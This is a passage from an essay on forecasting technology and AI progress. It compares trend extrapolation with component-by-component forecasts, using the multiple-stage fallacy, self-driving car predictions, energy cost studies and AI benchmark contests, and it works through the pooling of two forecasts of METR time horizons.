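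*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* attributes the growth of time horizons up to early 2025 to better logical reasoning, better tool use, and greater reliability and self-awareness in carrying out tasks. A forecaster who had added reasoning to her list could still have left out the other two.

### Multiplying doubts

When a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of many necessary steps, small doubts about each step become a large doubt about the whole. Ten steps at 90 per cent each give 35 per cent overall, while ten at 70 per cent give 3 per cent, a twelvefold difference. Few people can judge whether a step in AI development has a 70 or a 90 per cent chance of happening.

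Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains how this method can go wrong. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50 per cent chance at each, and so at most 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75 per cent.

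Arbital accepts that 2 per cent may have been a reasonable forecast in 2015. Silver's more likely mistake was in the later stages, where he should have assumed a candidate strong enough to have passed the earlier ones. Arbital adds that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look improbable by listing enough stages. Some stages may also prove unnecessary. For example, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth.

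A calculation shows how large the first mistake can be. Suppose each of ten steps has a 70 per cent chance, but all of them depend on how hard the field is. There is an even chance that it is easy, with 95 per cent at every step, or hard, with 45 per cent. Multiplying 70 per cent by itself ten times gives 3 per cent, but the correct answer is

½ × 0.95¹⁰ + ½ × 0.45¹⁰ = 30 per cent

Each success is evidence that the field is easy, so the forecaster should raise the probability of success with each step, from 70 per cent for the first to 79 for the second, 86 for the third and almost 95 for the tenth.

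Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. A plan that needs many uncertain things to go right is improbable. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) defended the method after the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of the chance that frozen people could one day be revived. Jefftk had used conditional probabilities, though he agreed that it is hard to fully imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened. He also admitted that his first version included so many categories of "other" problems that these alone gave a 75 per cent chance of failure.

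Still, jefftk thinks that going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long projects take. He points out that businesses use the method successfully to estimate how many potential customers will buy something. But businesses can often count how many people complete each step, whereas an AI forecaster usually has to imagine the later steps. Yudkowsky gave two examples of failure, too few to establish how often the method goes wrong.

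Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say they conditioned each step on the earlier ones, which raised some of their estimates and lowered others. If AI is on course to transform the economy, they expect people to build chip factories and power stations much faster than today. But they also expect a higher risk of war and regulation, because rival countries would feel threatened and workers would fear for their jobs. Correct conditioning can therefore lower a probability as well as raise it. Technical steps are more likely to succeed together, so forecasters should check those estimates first for excessive doubt.

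A forecaster can test her estimates by dividing the same event into a different number of steps. Five steps at 70 per cent each give the event a 17 per cent chance. If she splits each step in two and gives every half 70 per cent, the result drops to 3 per cent, although the event has not changed. To be consistent, she would have to give each half about 84 per cent.

### Effort moves to the bottleneck

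Developers can also move people and money to whatever is delaying a system. The colleague in the first example listed three problems that needed two, three and six years, and answered six years because he assumed the three teams would work separately. If the teams are the same size, the three problems need 11 team-years of work. Teams that could move to the remaining problems without slowing down would finish in three years and eight months. If each team worked at half its usual rate on another team's problem, they would need four years and three months.

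This requires developers to know what the bottleneck is, have useful work on it for more people to do, and have a reason to pay for that work. Ayres says venture capitalists look for fields where a relatively small research effort may bring a large return. The part of a system that most needs work may offer a poor return, and investors will then put their money elsewhere.

If this effect were strong in AI, weak abilities should be catching up with strong ones. METR did not find this in its comparison of domains, which used data up to early 2025. Computer use was about two years behind software and reasoning and was not clearly gaining on them. Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months to double its performance, compared with two to six months for software and reasoning. METR had few domains with short horizons, so it could not tell whether such domains would catch up or stagnate. Until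 there is better evidence, assuming that weak abilities will stay behind is safer than assuming that extra effort will close the gap.

### A forecast of maturity can cause a slowdown

Specialists may also mistake the results of their own decisions for a technical limit. Christensen (1992), in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part I*, found that component technologies in the disk-drive industry improved along S-curves, but that progress flattened at different points in different firms. Some firms got far more performance than others out of the same technologies, which would be hard to explain if all of them had reached a physical limit.

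Christensen suggests that a forecast of maturity may cause the lack of progress it predicts. Managers who believe that a component can't improve much further may move their engineers to other work, and the component then stops improving. The forecast then looks correct inside the firm. But it is too low for the industry if a competitor keeps improving the same component, because the best firm sets the industry's record. If every firm believes the forecast, nobody learns how much further the component could have improved.

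Some of the progress that specialists leave out of their forecasts may come from techniques they already know. Firms that switched aggressively to new component technologies gained no strategic advantage over those that kept improving the old ones. New entrants were also worse than established firms at developing and using new components. These findings contrast with the usual explanation for envelope curves, which is that progress continues because new techniques replace exhausted ones.

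The same could happen in AI if a developer decided that larger training runs were no longer worthwhile and spent its computation on reasoning training instead. Its progress from larger runs would stop, even if the method had not reached a limit. A forecaster who hears that one company has reached a limit should check whether its competitors are still improving with the same method.

Christensen's study of disk drives gives another reason that lists of components can be incomplete. A drive's performance depends on its architecture as well as its components, so engineers can improve it by arranging the parts differently. In AI, the harness plays a similar role to architecture, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A forecast based only on the model's abilities would miss gains from a better harness.

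### When the weakest part decides

If a system needs every part to work, a forecast that leaves one out will be too optimistic. Suppose a job has three independent obstacles, each with five independent routes around it, and each route has a 20 per cent chance of working.

| What the forecaster counts | Forecast |
|---|---|
| All three obstacles, one route for each | 0.8% |
| All three obstacles, all five routes for each | 30% |
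| One obstacle, all five routes for it | 67% |

The correct answer is 30 per cent. The first forecaster is too pessimistic because she missed solutions, and the third is too optimistic because she missed obstacles.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare the problem to crossing a foggy forest where boulders block some of the paths. Many blocked paths do not prove that there is no way through, and a promising path may be blocked further on. In 1920 a *New York Times* editorial declared spaceflight impossible because a rocket would have nothing to push against in a vacuum, but the writer had forgotten that a rocket can push against the fuel it expels.

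Forecasts from components can also come out too early, as they did for OpenWorm, a project to simulate the behaviour of the worm *C. elegans*. The animal has 302 neurons and 95 muscle cells, and biologists had already mapped the connections between the neurons, so the list of parts seemed nearly complete. The project's leaders expected success by 2014, or 2020 at the latest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reported in 2023 that after a decade of work the simulated worms still could not crawl or eat.

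The obstacle a forecaster overlooks may even belong to another industry. Seventeenth-century scientists knew that accurate navigation required a clock that a ship's motion would not disturb. The eventual solution was a spring-driven clock, but according to Ayres, nobody could easily make good enough spring steel until the 1740s. A forecaster listing the problems of clockmaking could well have left out steelmaking.

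Even a forecaster with a complete list of obstacles can predict too early a date. Suppose there are five independent obstacles, each with an even chance of being solved within five years. A forecaster who takes the longest of the five estimates will predict five years, but the chance that all five are solved by then is only 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. For an even chance that all five are solved, each must have an 87 per cent chance. If each estimate is uncertain by a factor of two (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), the obstacles reach that level after about 11 years.

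The same arithmetic applies to the steps within one task. A model that succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time completes a hundred independent steps without a mistake in only 37 per cent of attempts. Raising its success rate per step to 99.9 per cent raises that figure to 90 per cent. According to METR's summary of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, AI agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. A forecaster who tests those skills one at a time could therefore conclude that a system is almost ready for long tasks when it still fails most of them.

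METR says the date a whole job is automated will probably depend on the last of its skills to be automated. It notes that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that benchmarks barely cover the skills they require. It also expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A necessary skill with a horizon a thousand times shorter than the software horizon is ten doublings behind. That delays automation by 3.6 years if the skill's horizon doubles every 131 days, and by nearly 17 years if it improves as slowly as Tesla's self-driving system.

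### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best-known AI technology that forecasters expected too early. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 forecasts made between 1940 and 2023. When they published the list in June 2023, they judged 27 too optimistic and could not yet judge the other four. The table gives a selection.

| Made in | Forecaster | Predicted year |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | *Magic Motorways*, a book | 1960 |
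| 1965 | Herbert Simon, AI researcher | 1985 |
| 2010 | US Secretary of Transportation | 2025 |
| 2012 | A founder of Google | 2017 |
| 2014 | A director of Waymo | 2017–2020 |
| 2015 | Chief executive of Uber | 2030 |
| 2016 | Standing committee of Stanford's AI100 study | 2020 |
| 2016 | Chief executive of Ford | 2021 |
| 2019 | Chief executive of Tesla | 2020 |

The list is weaker evidence about component-level forecasting than the 27 misses suggest. Many of the forecasts came from company heads with a product to promote, and Tesla's chief executive made eight of the 31. The list does not show how the forecasters arrived at their dates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were also arguing that AI progress would be slower than many people expected, so they had a reason to look for failed predictions.

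Whether a forecast counts as correct also depends on how the event is defined. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that some forecasters meant widespread use or cars on general sale, and they acknowledged that a few predictions would be correct if pilot taxi services counted. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. A forecast of 2020 was therefore right if one city was enough, but at least six years too early if the cars had to be able to drive almost anywhere.

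By late 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 US metropolitan areas. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 earlier in 2026, doubling roughly every seven months. But each service covers a limited area. The San Diego service covered about 50 square miles when it opened in September, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*.

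Some of the remaining obstacles have little to do with driving. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports that Waymo still cannot take passengers to or from the city's main airport. An airport representative had said Waymo would have to wait for a new automated train, which will open in February 2027 at the earliest. An engineer listing the problems of self-driving in 2015 would probably not have included the wait for an airport train. In San Diego, drivers complain that robotaxis take up public charging stations, and some local officials want more power to restrict the service.

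The main technical obstacle to self-driving cars was reliability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that early demonstrations misled forecasters because a car can handle ordinary traffic long before it can handle the many rare situations. Learning about those situations is slow because a car company has to run large fleets on real roads, which costs billions of dollars.

A trend in the right measure could have led to more cautious forecasts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks calls the rate of human intervention the key metric for self-driving cars (Brooks 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*). Suppose, using invented figures, that a demonstration car needs help every 100 miles and a driverless service can fail at most once every 100,000 miles. Closing that gap takes ten doublings, or nearly 17 years at the 20-month doubling time METR found for Tesla. But extrapolating the trend only works if the data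 include the difficult situations. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that the intervention trends looked promising too, but progress on rare situations was still slow.

By 2023 many investors had become pessimistic about self-driving cars. Uber and Lyft had stopped developing them, the start-up Argo AI had shut down, and the valuations of self-driving start-ups had fallen by 81 per cent in two years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered these companies and their investors best placed to judge the technology. They wrote that it was not obvious that AI drivers would match human drivers in cost and quality by 2043.

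Waymo's growth since then makes that doubt look excessive, at least about quality. Crashes involving its taxis tripled in Los Angeles County in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the company has reported fewer crashes per million miles every year since 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times. The ride and crash figures do not show whether Waymo can match the cost of a human driver. Still, other firms' decisions to quit were a poor guide to what Waymo could achieve, much as one disk-drive maker's plateau was to its competitors' progress. In the 2010s people made forecasts about self-driving cars that were too early, and a few years later they probably made some that were too late.

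### Signs of which way a forecast will err

A forecaster can use the following questions to judge in which direction her list is more likely to be wrong.

| Question | Likely to be too late | Likely to be too early |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success? | One system succeeds once | Almost every use must succeed |
| How do the listed items combine? | Any one of them is enough | All of them are necessary |
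| What is the forecast based on? | The limits of current methods | A successful demonstration |
| How can developers test an attempt? | Quickly and cheaply, by computer | Slowly, in the real world |
| Who must cooperate? | The developer alone | Regulators, customers and other firms |
| How has the list changed over time? | People keep finding ways around items | People keep adding items |

The last question is the most useful, because the forecaster can answer it from past records. She can look up what specialists listed as obstacles three years ago and count how many turned out not to matter and how many new ones appeared. If most disappeared without anyone solving them directly, some of today's obstacles will probably disappear that way too.

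The first column fits the self-contained month-long software job better because the AI needs to succeed on only half of its attempts, a computer can check much of the work, and developers can try many approaches without asking permission. The colleague's estimate of six years is therefore more likely to be too long than too short, although he should still allow for obstacles missing from his list. The second column fits better if the forecast is about when a company will let AI do a programmer's whole job unsupervised, because the AI must also deal with clients and rarely make serious mistakes.

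## What scored forecasts show

Finding out whether forecasts from overall trends or from components are more accurate requires old forecasts of both kinds and a record of what happened next. The best collection comes from energy technology, where costs have standard units and researchers have surveyed experts for many years. The evidence from AI is newer and comes mostly from contests and panels.

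### Experts and trends in energy

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of forecast with actual 2019 costs for six energy technologies that had both expert forecasts and cost records. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, in which researchers ask specialists for a likely future cost and a range around it. The other forecasts came from four statistical models that extend past costs, either over time or, following Wright's law, with total installed capacity. The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead.

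The trend-based models' median forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the Italian climate centre CMCC's account of the study. The models' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, also contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. But both methods' median forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy, markets and society, which a trend fitted to earlier data could not include.

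Six technologies are too few to settle the question. If both methods were equally good and the six comparisons were independent, the models would still do better in at least five of them 11 per cent of the time. The comparisons were not in fact independent, because the same policies and markets affected several of the technologies. The researchers warn against concluding that models are better in general.

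The study is also an imperfect test of component-level forecasting, because an expert asked for a forecast may extend a curve in her head rather than work through a list of obstacles. Experts also aren't always more cautious than models. When Meng and colleagues forecast the costs of ten technologies in 2030, the models gave lower costs than the experts did for the more modular technologies, which consist of many small identical units, as solar farms do, and higher costs for the less modular ones.

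Experts' forecast ranges are a clearer weakness. Their ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than the models'. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that earlier reviews also found experts seriously overconfident, with actual values too often outside the forecast range.

In a 2015 survey, wind power specialists gave a low estimate of future costs, with only a 10 per cent chance that actual costs would be lower. By 2019 and 2020, the costs of both onshore and offshore wind had fallen below that estimate, according to Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021). In a new survey in 2020, 140 experts forecast costs about half as high as those forecast in 2015.

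But a forecast based on the long-run trend would also have been too cautious. Forecasters describe such trends by the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative capacity doubles. For onshore wind, Berkeley Lab estimates a rate of 35 to 46 per cent over the preceding five years, two to four times the historical rate. It suggests several possible causes, including competitive auctions, larger turbines, low interest rates and cheap materials. Interest rates don't depend on wind technology and have since risen, so part of the unexpected fall in cost may have been luck.

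*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared formulas for extending a trend across 62 technologies. It did not compare them with experts, though Wagenvoort's thesis cites it as showing that statistical models beat expert cost forecasts for 48 of the 62, which would be much stronger evidence. The paper does contain a good example of a trend forecast that went against recent data. Solar costs had been rising when the data ended in 2009, but Nagy and colleagues extended the long-run fall. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for household systems in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents.

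### Limits built into energy models

Climate researchers use integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy and the energy system together, to estimate the cost of climate policies. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6 per cent a year, which compounds to 23 per cent over ten years. None reached 6 per cent a year, which compounds to 46 per cent. The actual fall was 15 per cent a year, which compounds to 80 per cent.

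This result is relevant to component-level forecasts because of how the teams built the models. Many of the models already included a trend, Wright's law. The modellers then added limits, such as a cost floor and a maximum installation speed, because without limits a model can project that cheap technologies will be built faster than is physically possible. But nobody knew where the limits should be, and real costs repeatedly fell below the assumed floors. Each added limit can only make a projection more pessimistic, just as leaving out a technique makes a specialist's forecast more pessimistic.

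There are two reasons not to read too much into the size of the miss. The teams were exploring scenarios and did not intend their projections as forecasts. Way and colleagues' method did reasonably well on past data for solar, wind and batteries, but they supplied it with the amounts that people later installed, which a real forecaster would have had to guess. In one fairer comparison they mention, a forecast of 2020 solar costs published in 2010 using Wright's law was far more accurate than the energy models' projections from the same time.

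Solar power is also an unusually successful technology. Way and colleagues say the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Capturing carbon dioxide for use in oil fields, for instance, has not become cheaper in 50 years. The energy models' projections were better for fossil fuels. A forecaster who assumed in 2010 that every promising energy technology would follow solar's path would have made large errors by being too optimistic. But *Clean technology cost projections*, a more recent collection of cost data, says many projections for fast-improving technologies such as solar and batteries are still too pessimistic.

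Wilson (2010), in *Growth dynamics of energy technologies*, found similar caution in how much of each technology the scenarios included. He fitted logistic curves to the historical growth of energy technologies and recorded each one's final installed capacity and the time it took to grow from 10 to 90 per cent of that capacity. Technologies that grew larger took longer, and the relationship was very consistent. He then fitted the same curves to the future growth of low-carbon technologies in one widely used model. Their growth was generally conservative by historical standards, even in scenarios with strict climate policy, and Wilson thought the most likely reason was cautious settings in the model. However, he compared the scenarios with past growth, not with what happened afterwards.

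Trend forecasts do not always exceed such scenarios. Wagenvoort's median forecast for solar in 2050 is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than in nearly all the scenarios in the latest assessment by the UN's climate panel. The same method gives about 5,000 for wind, less than in many of those scenarios, though it is too early to score either forecast.

One component-level method has a good record so far. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work from 2024 in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex each component of a technology was and how much each installation needed customising, rather than what the technology would cost in future. They then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs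 by 83 to 100 per cent. Wide ranges overlap more easily than narrow ones, and three technologies is a very small sample. Still, the result suggests that experts can judge components well, and that their forecasts go wrong when they have to turn those judgements into a cost or a date.

### Averages and single tasks in AI

David Owen of Epoch AI tested whether a model's overall performance is easier to predict than its performance on particular tasks. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), he related benchmark scores to training compute for eleven families of models, then used the smaller models to predict the scores of larger ones. For models with ten times as much compute, his predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, and 18 points for scores on individual tasks.

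Averaging reduces errors that differ from task to task. If the errors on 23 tasks were independent, an average error of 18 points on each would shrink to about 18/√23, or just under 4 points, for the group. The actual error of 6 points suggests that the tasks also share some of their error, which averaging cannot remove. This comparison is rough because the 18-point and 6-point figures cover overlapping but different sets of tasks. Owen's result supports using broad measures such as the ECI, but it does not show whether component-level forecasts predict capabilities later than they arrive, because forecasts with an average error of 18 points could be too high as often as too low.

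His models also predate reasoning training, and he predicted scores from compute, not dates. More recently, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) used dates in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They tested six methods on past results from 38 models and chose one that extends the trend in a general rating of models and converts the rating into a benchmark score. With it, they predicted that the best AI agents would score 87 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark, at the beginning of 2026.

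They warned that this forecast might be too low, because the method did not account for models that compute for longer on each answer. It was slightly too high, as Anthropic reported about 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. The benchmark's faulty tests may partly explain the difference, and a trend in general ability cannot reveal a fault in one benchmark. Such a fault affects the ECI less, but the forecasts in the ECI's back-test depended heavily on the window.

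### A contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The other two test how well systems recognize images despite deliberate interference and recognize actions in videos. Steinhardt published the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The last column below shows the odds of success implied by the actual score, divided by the odds implied by the forecast.

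| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.0 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 1.6 |
| Video actions | 73.0% | 75.3% | 1.1 |
| Images with interference | 70.4% | 66.6% | 0.8 |

The error on MATH was very large. The forecasters had expected a score of about 52 per cent in 2025, four years ahead, but the record almost reached that level in the first year. Google's Minerva, a large language model with extra training on mathematical text, set the record. It wrote out its working, produced many answers to each problem and chose the most common one. None of these techniques was unusual, but together they raised the record from 6.9 per cent at the time of the contest.

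A trend forecaster might have done no better on MATH, because the benchmark was only a few months old and had hardly any trend to extend. The forecasters were too optimistic about image recognition. The contest therefore shows how badly people underestimated language models in one year, but it shows much less about AI in general.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included both superforecasters and specialists. The institute's 2025 paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored their forecasts. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The last question concerns gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

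| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the specialists were closer on every question. This is evidence against the idea that detailed knowledge makes people too cautious. If knowing the obstacles were the main cause of the low forecasts, the specialists should have done worse than the generalists. Perhaps the specialists also knew more about promising methods or followed recent results more closely.

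Participants in the same tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two other technologies. Green hydrogen became cheaper, and the removal of carbon dioxide from the air grew, more slowly than they expected. Both technologies depend on large industrial plants, where developers cannot test their work quickly by computer.

The institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts. The panel's median forecast for the best model's score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, was 14%, and the actual score was 33%. The panel also expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but the record had already reached 3.1 hours in May. If it doubled every 196 days from then, it would reach about 7 hours by the end of the year, and if it doubled every 131 days, it would reach about 11. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research,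 the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The time-horizon forecast also shows why a panel's errors are weak evidence about component-level forecasting. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's first suite. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 requires three doublings in 511 days, or about 170 days each, which is between METR's doubling times since 2019 and since 2023. A panellist could have arrived at 3.4 hours by extending a trend fitted over a long period, by listing obstacles or by intuition. The median combines forecasts made in all these ways, so an error could come from fitting a trend to the wrong period as easily as from overlooking a technique.

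### Forecasts that came out too early

Some recent AI forecasts have been too cautious, but the scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. It predicted that AI agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best models scored about 75 per cent. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, graded it and found that progress on the measures it could check had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A later grading raised this to about 75 per cent.

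At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, events take about one and a half times as long. The scenario appeared in April 2025 and placed the superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months later. A constant 65 per cent would move that to about March 2028, and 75 per cent to November 2027. Both dates are still earlier than most forecasts, so progress can be slower than the scenario and still much faster than other forecasts predicted. The scenario was also faster than the median forecasts of most of the people who wrote it.

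The grading does not clearly count against either method, because *AI 2027* combined an accelerating trend with a list of gaps, and a single figure for the overall pace cannot show which was wrong.

On Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of many participants, the predicted date for the first "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026, even as models set records on most benchmarks. In late July 2026 it was 23 August 2028. To qualify, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test, answer questions about ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. The date depends on whichever of these four comes last, and on somebody running all the tests on one system, so rapid progress in programming need not bring it forward.

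Some of the movement may reflect only the passing of time. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 25 per cent chance of happening in any given year, which puts her median date 2.4 years away. If a year passes without the event and she still believes in the same yearly chance, her median is again 2.4 years away, so the date has moved a year later. This can happen without any mistake on her part or any slowdown in the technology.

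### What a direct test would need

Cotra's biological anchors are closer to a direct test, because she wrote down her components, but her final date is still in the future and she is only one forecaster. In a proper test, people would predict the same quantity for the same date, using the same information but different methods. Organisers would assign the methods at random, since people who prefer trends may differ in other ways from people who prefer components. One group would fix a data series and a time window, then extend the trend. Another would write down its components, estimate each one and state how they combine. A third could answer however it liked, to show whether either method improves on ordinary judgement.

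Each forecaster should give a full probability distribution, which organisers can score for accuracy and overconfidence. Organisers should also record whether each result was above or below the forecaster's median, to measure bias. Questions about the value of a measure on a fixed date are safer than questions about when an event will happen, because events that happen early can be scored first. Suppose a group predicts that ten events will each happen at the end of 2028, and three have happened by the end of 2026. Anyone who scores only those three will find that every forecast was too late. The other seven may not happen until the 2030s, in which case most of the forecasts were too early.

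The test would also need many questions. If component-level forecasts are too cautious 70 per cent of the time, organisers need about 47 independent questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bias by the usual standard of significance. Questions about AI are far from independent, because one new training method can raise dozens of scores at once. If the results of any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions provide about as much information as

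n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred questions are worth about nine, and no number of them is worth more than ten. Adding benchmarks to one contest therefore helps very little. Organisers would have to repeat the test over several years and include other technologies, chosen before anyone knows which of them will succeed.

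## Combining the two in one forecast

Nobody has tested the two methods against each other, so a forecaster has no measured error rates to use in deciding which to trust on a new question. She can still make both forecasts and combine them, because they fail in different ways. Past performance doesn't show when a trend will end, and a list of components is usually incomplete.

### The procedure

1. Write down the event, the date and who will measure the result.
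2. Extend the trend with several time windows and turn the results into a probability. This is the central estimate.
3. Make the component-level forecast separately, ideally by asking someone who has not seen the first result.
4. Use the components to set limits on the trend. Lower the growth rate only where a component gives a reason and an approximate date, such as the year when spending can no longer keep growing.
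5. If the two forecasts are far apart, find out why before averaging them.
6. Fix the weights in writing, then pool the forecasts.
7. List the results that would change the forecast, and set a date to check for them.

Step 4 includes its condition because a forecaster who dislikes the date a trend implies can always find an obstacle to justify a later one. For step 7, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if either AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own or AI automates more than half of AI research.

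### When will the time horizon reach a working month?

Suppose that in spring 2026 a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that some public model released by the end of 2027 will have a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, METR's figure for a working month. METR's current suite can't measure a horizon that long, so she specifies that it be measured on whichever suite METR is using by then.

She starts from Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on 5 February 2026. The target is 3.8 doublings away. At METR's three published doubling times, the trend would reach it in January 2027, June 2027 or February 2028. To get a probability, she decides how much weight to give each rate and adds a fourth possibility, that the trend breaks and the doubling time lengthens to a year.

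| Doubling time | Weight | Doublings by the end of 2027 | Chance of reaching 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 days (since 2024) | 20% | 7.8 | over 99% |
| 130.8 days (since 2023) | 45% | 5.3 | 84% |
| 196.5 days (since 2019) | 25% | 3.5 | 43% |
| 365 days (a break) | 10% | 1.9 | 10% |

The chances in the last column allow for two errors. The starting value is uncertain by about 0.9 doublings, and she guesses that later records will scatter around the trend by 1.2. Together these give a standard deviation of √(0.9² + 1.2²), or 1.5 doublings. At the 2023 rate the margin is 1.5 doublings, or one standard deviation, which corresponds to an 84 per cent chance. The weighted average of the four chances is 70 per cent.

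Her colleague still sees the same three problems: memory, unnoticed mistakes and training on very long jobs. He gives developers a 70 per cent chance of solving or avoiding the first by the end of 2027. If they do, he gives them a 60 per cent chance on the second, and if they manage both, a 50 per cent chance on the third. Multiplying these gives a 21 per cent chance of managing all three, which he rounds to 20.

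To understand the 50-point gap, she asks him how long a task has to be before each problem matters. He answers that memory problems and unnoticed mistakes should already hurt performance on tasks of two or three days, and that the training problem begins at about a week. They write down his answers so they can check them long before the end of 2027.

### Pooling the two estimates

She gives the trend a weight of 0.7 and the components 0.3, so the pooled forecast is

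0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% = 55%

She favours the trend because the target is a point on the trend's scale, the tasks are self-contained, and trends did better than experts in the energy comparison. That evidence supports a weight above one half, but it doesn't show that 0.7 is better than 0.6 or 0.8. Each change of 0.1 moves the forecast by five points, so equal weights give 45 per cent and a weight of 0.9 gives 65. The averaging formula matters much less, since averaging the log odds instead of the probabilities at a weight of 0.7 gives 54 per cent rather than 55.

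She has to fix the weights before the result is known because afterwards she could choose whatever weights made her look right. Fixed weights also let her learn from the result. If we treat them as her confidence in each method, a model that reaches 167 hours in time raises the trend's weight to 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.55, or 0.89. If no model does, the weight falls to 0.47. One question isn't enough to settle which method is better.

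Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that in METR's November update (Kinniment et al.) the best recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Astra came out 210 days after Opus 4.6. The three published rates imply horizons of 25, 36 and 62 hours for that date, and the middle one is closest to a 40-hour week. The match is only rough, because most of the human times in the update are estimates. But the result counts against the colleague's first two problems, which should have slowed progress before it got this far. If he raises his probability of overcoming each one to 90 per cent, his forecast becomes 41 per cent and the pooled forecast 61 per cent, even if she leaves her trend forecast at 70 per cent.

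### A stricter bar, shared evidence and different work

Requiring 80% success makes the target harder to reach. The 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so the target is 6.1 doublings away instead of 3.8. With the same weights and errors, the trend forecast is 32%. If the colleague lowers his forecast to 10% because catching mistakes matters more at this standard, the pooled forecast is 25%.

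The weights should also depend on whether the two estimates share evidence. Suppose the trend's date is typically wrong by σ_T years and the components' date by σ_C, and the errors have a correlation of ρ. The weight on the trend that makes the average date most accurate is

(σ_C² − ρσ_Tσ_C) / (σ_T² + σ_C² − 2ρσ_Tσ_C)

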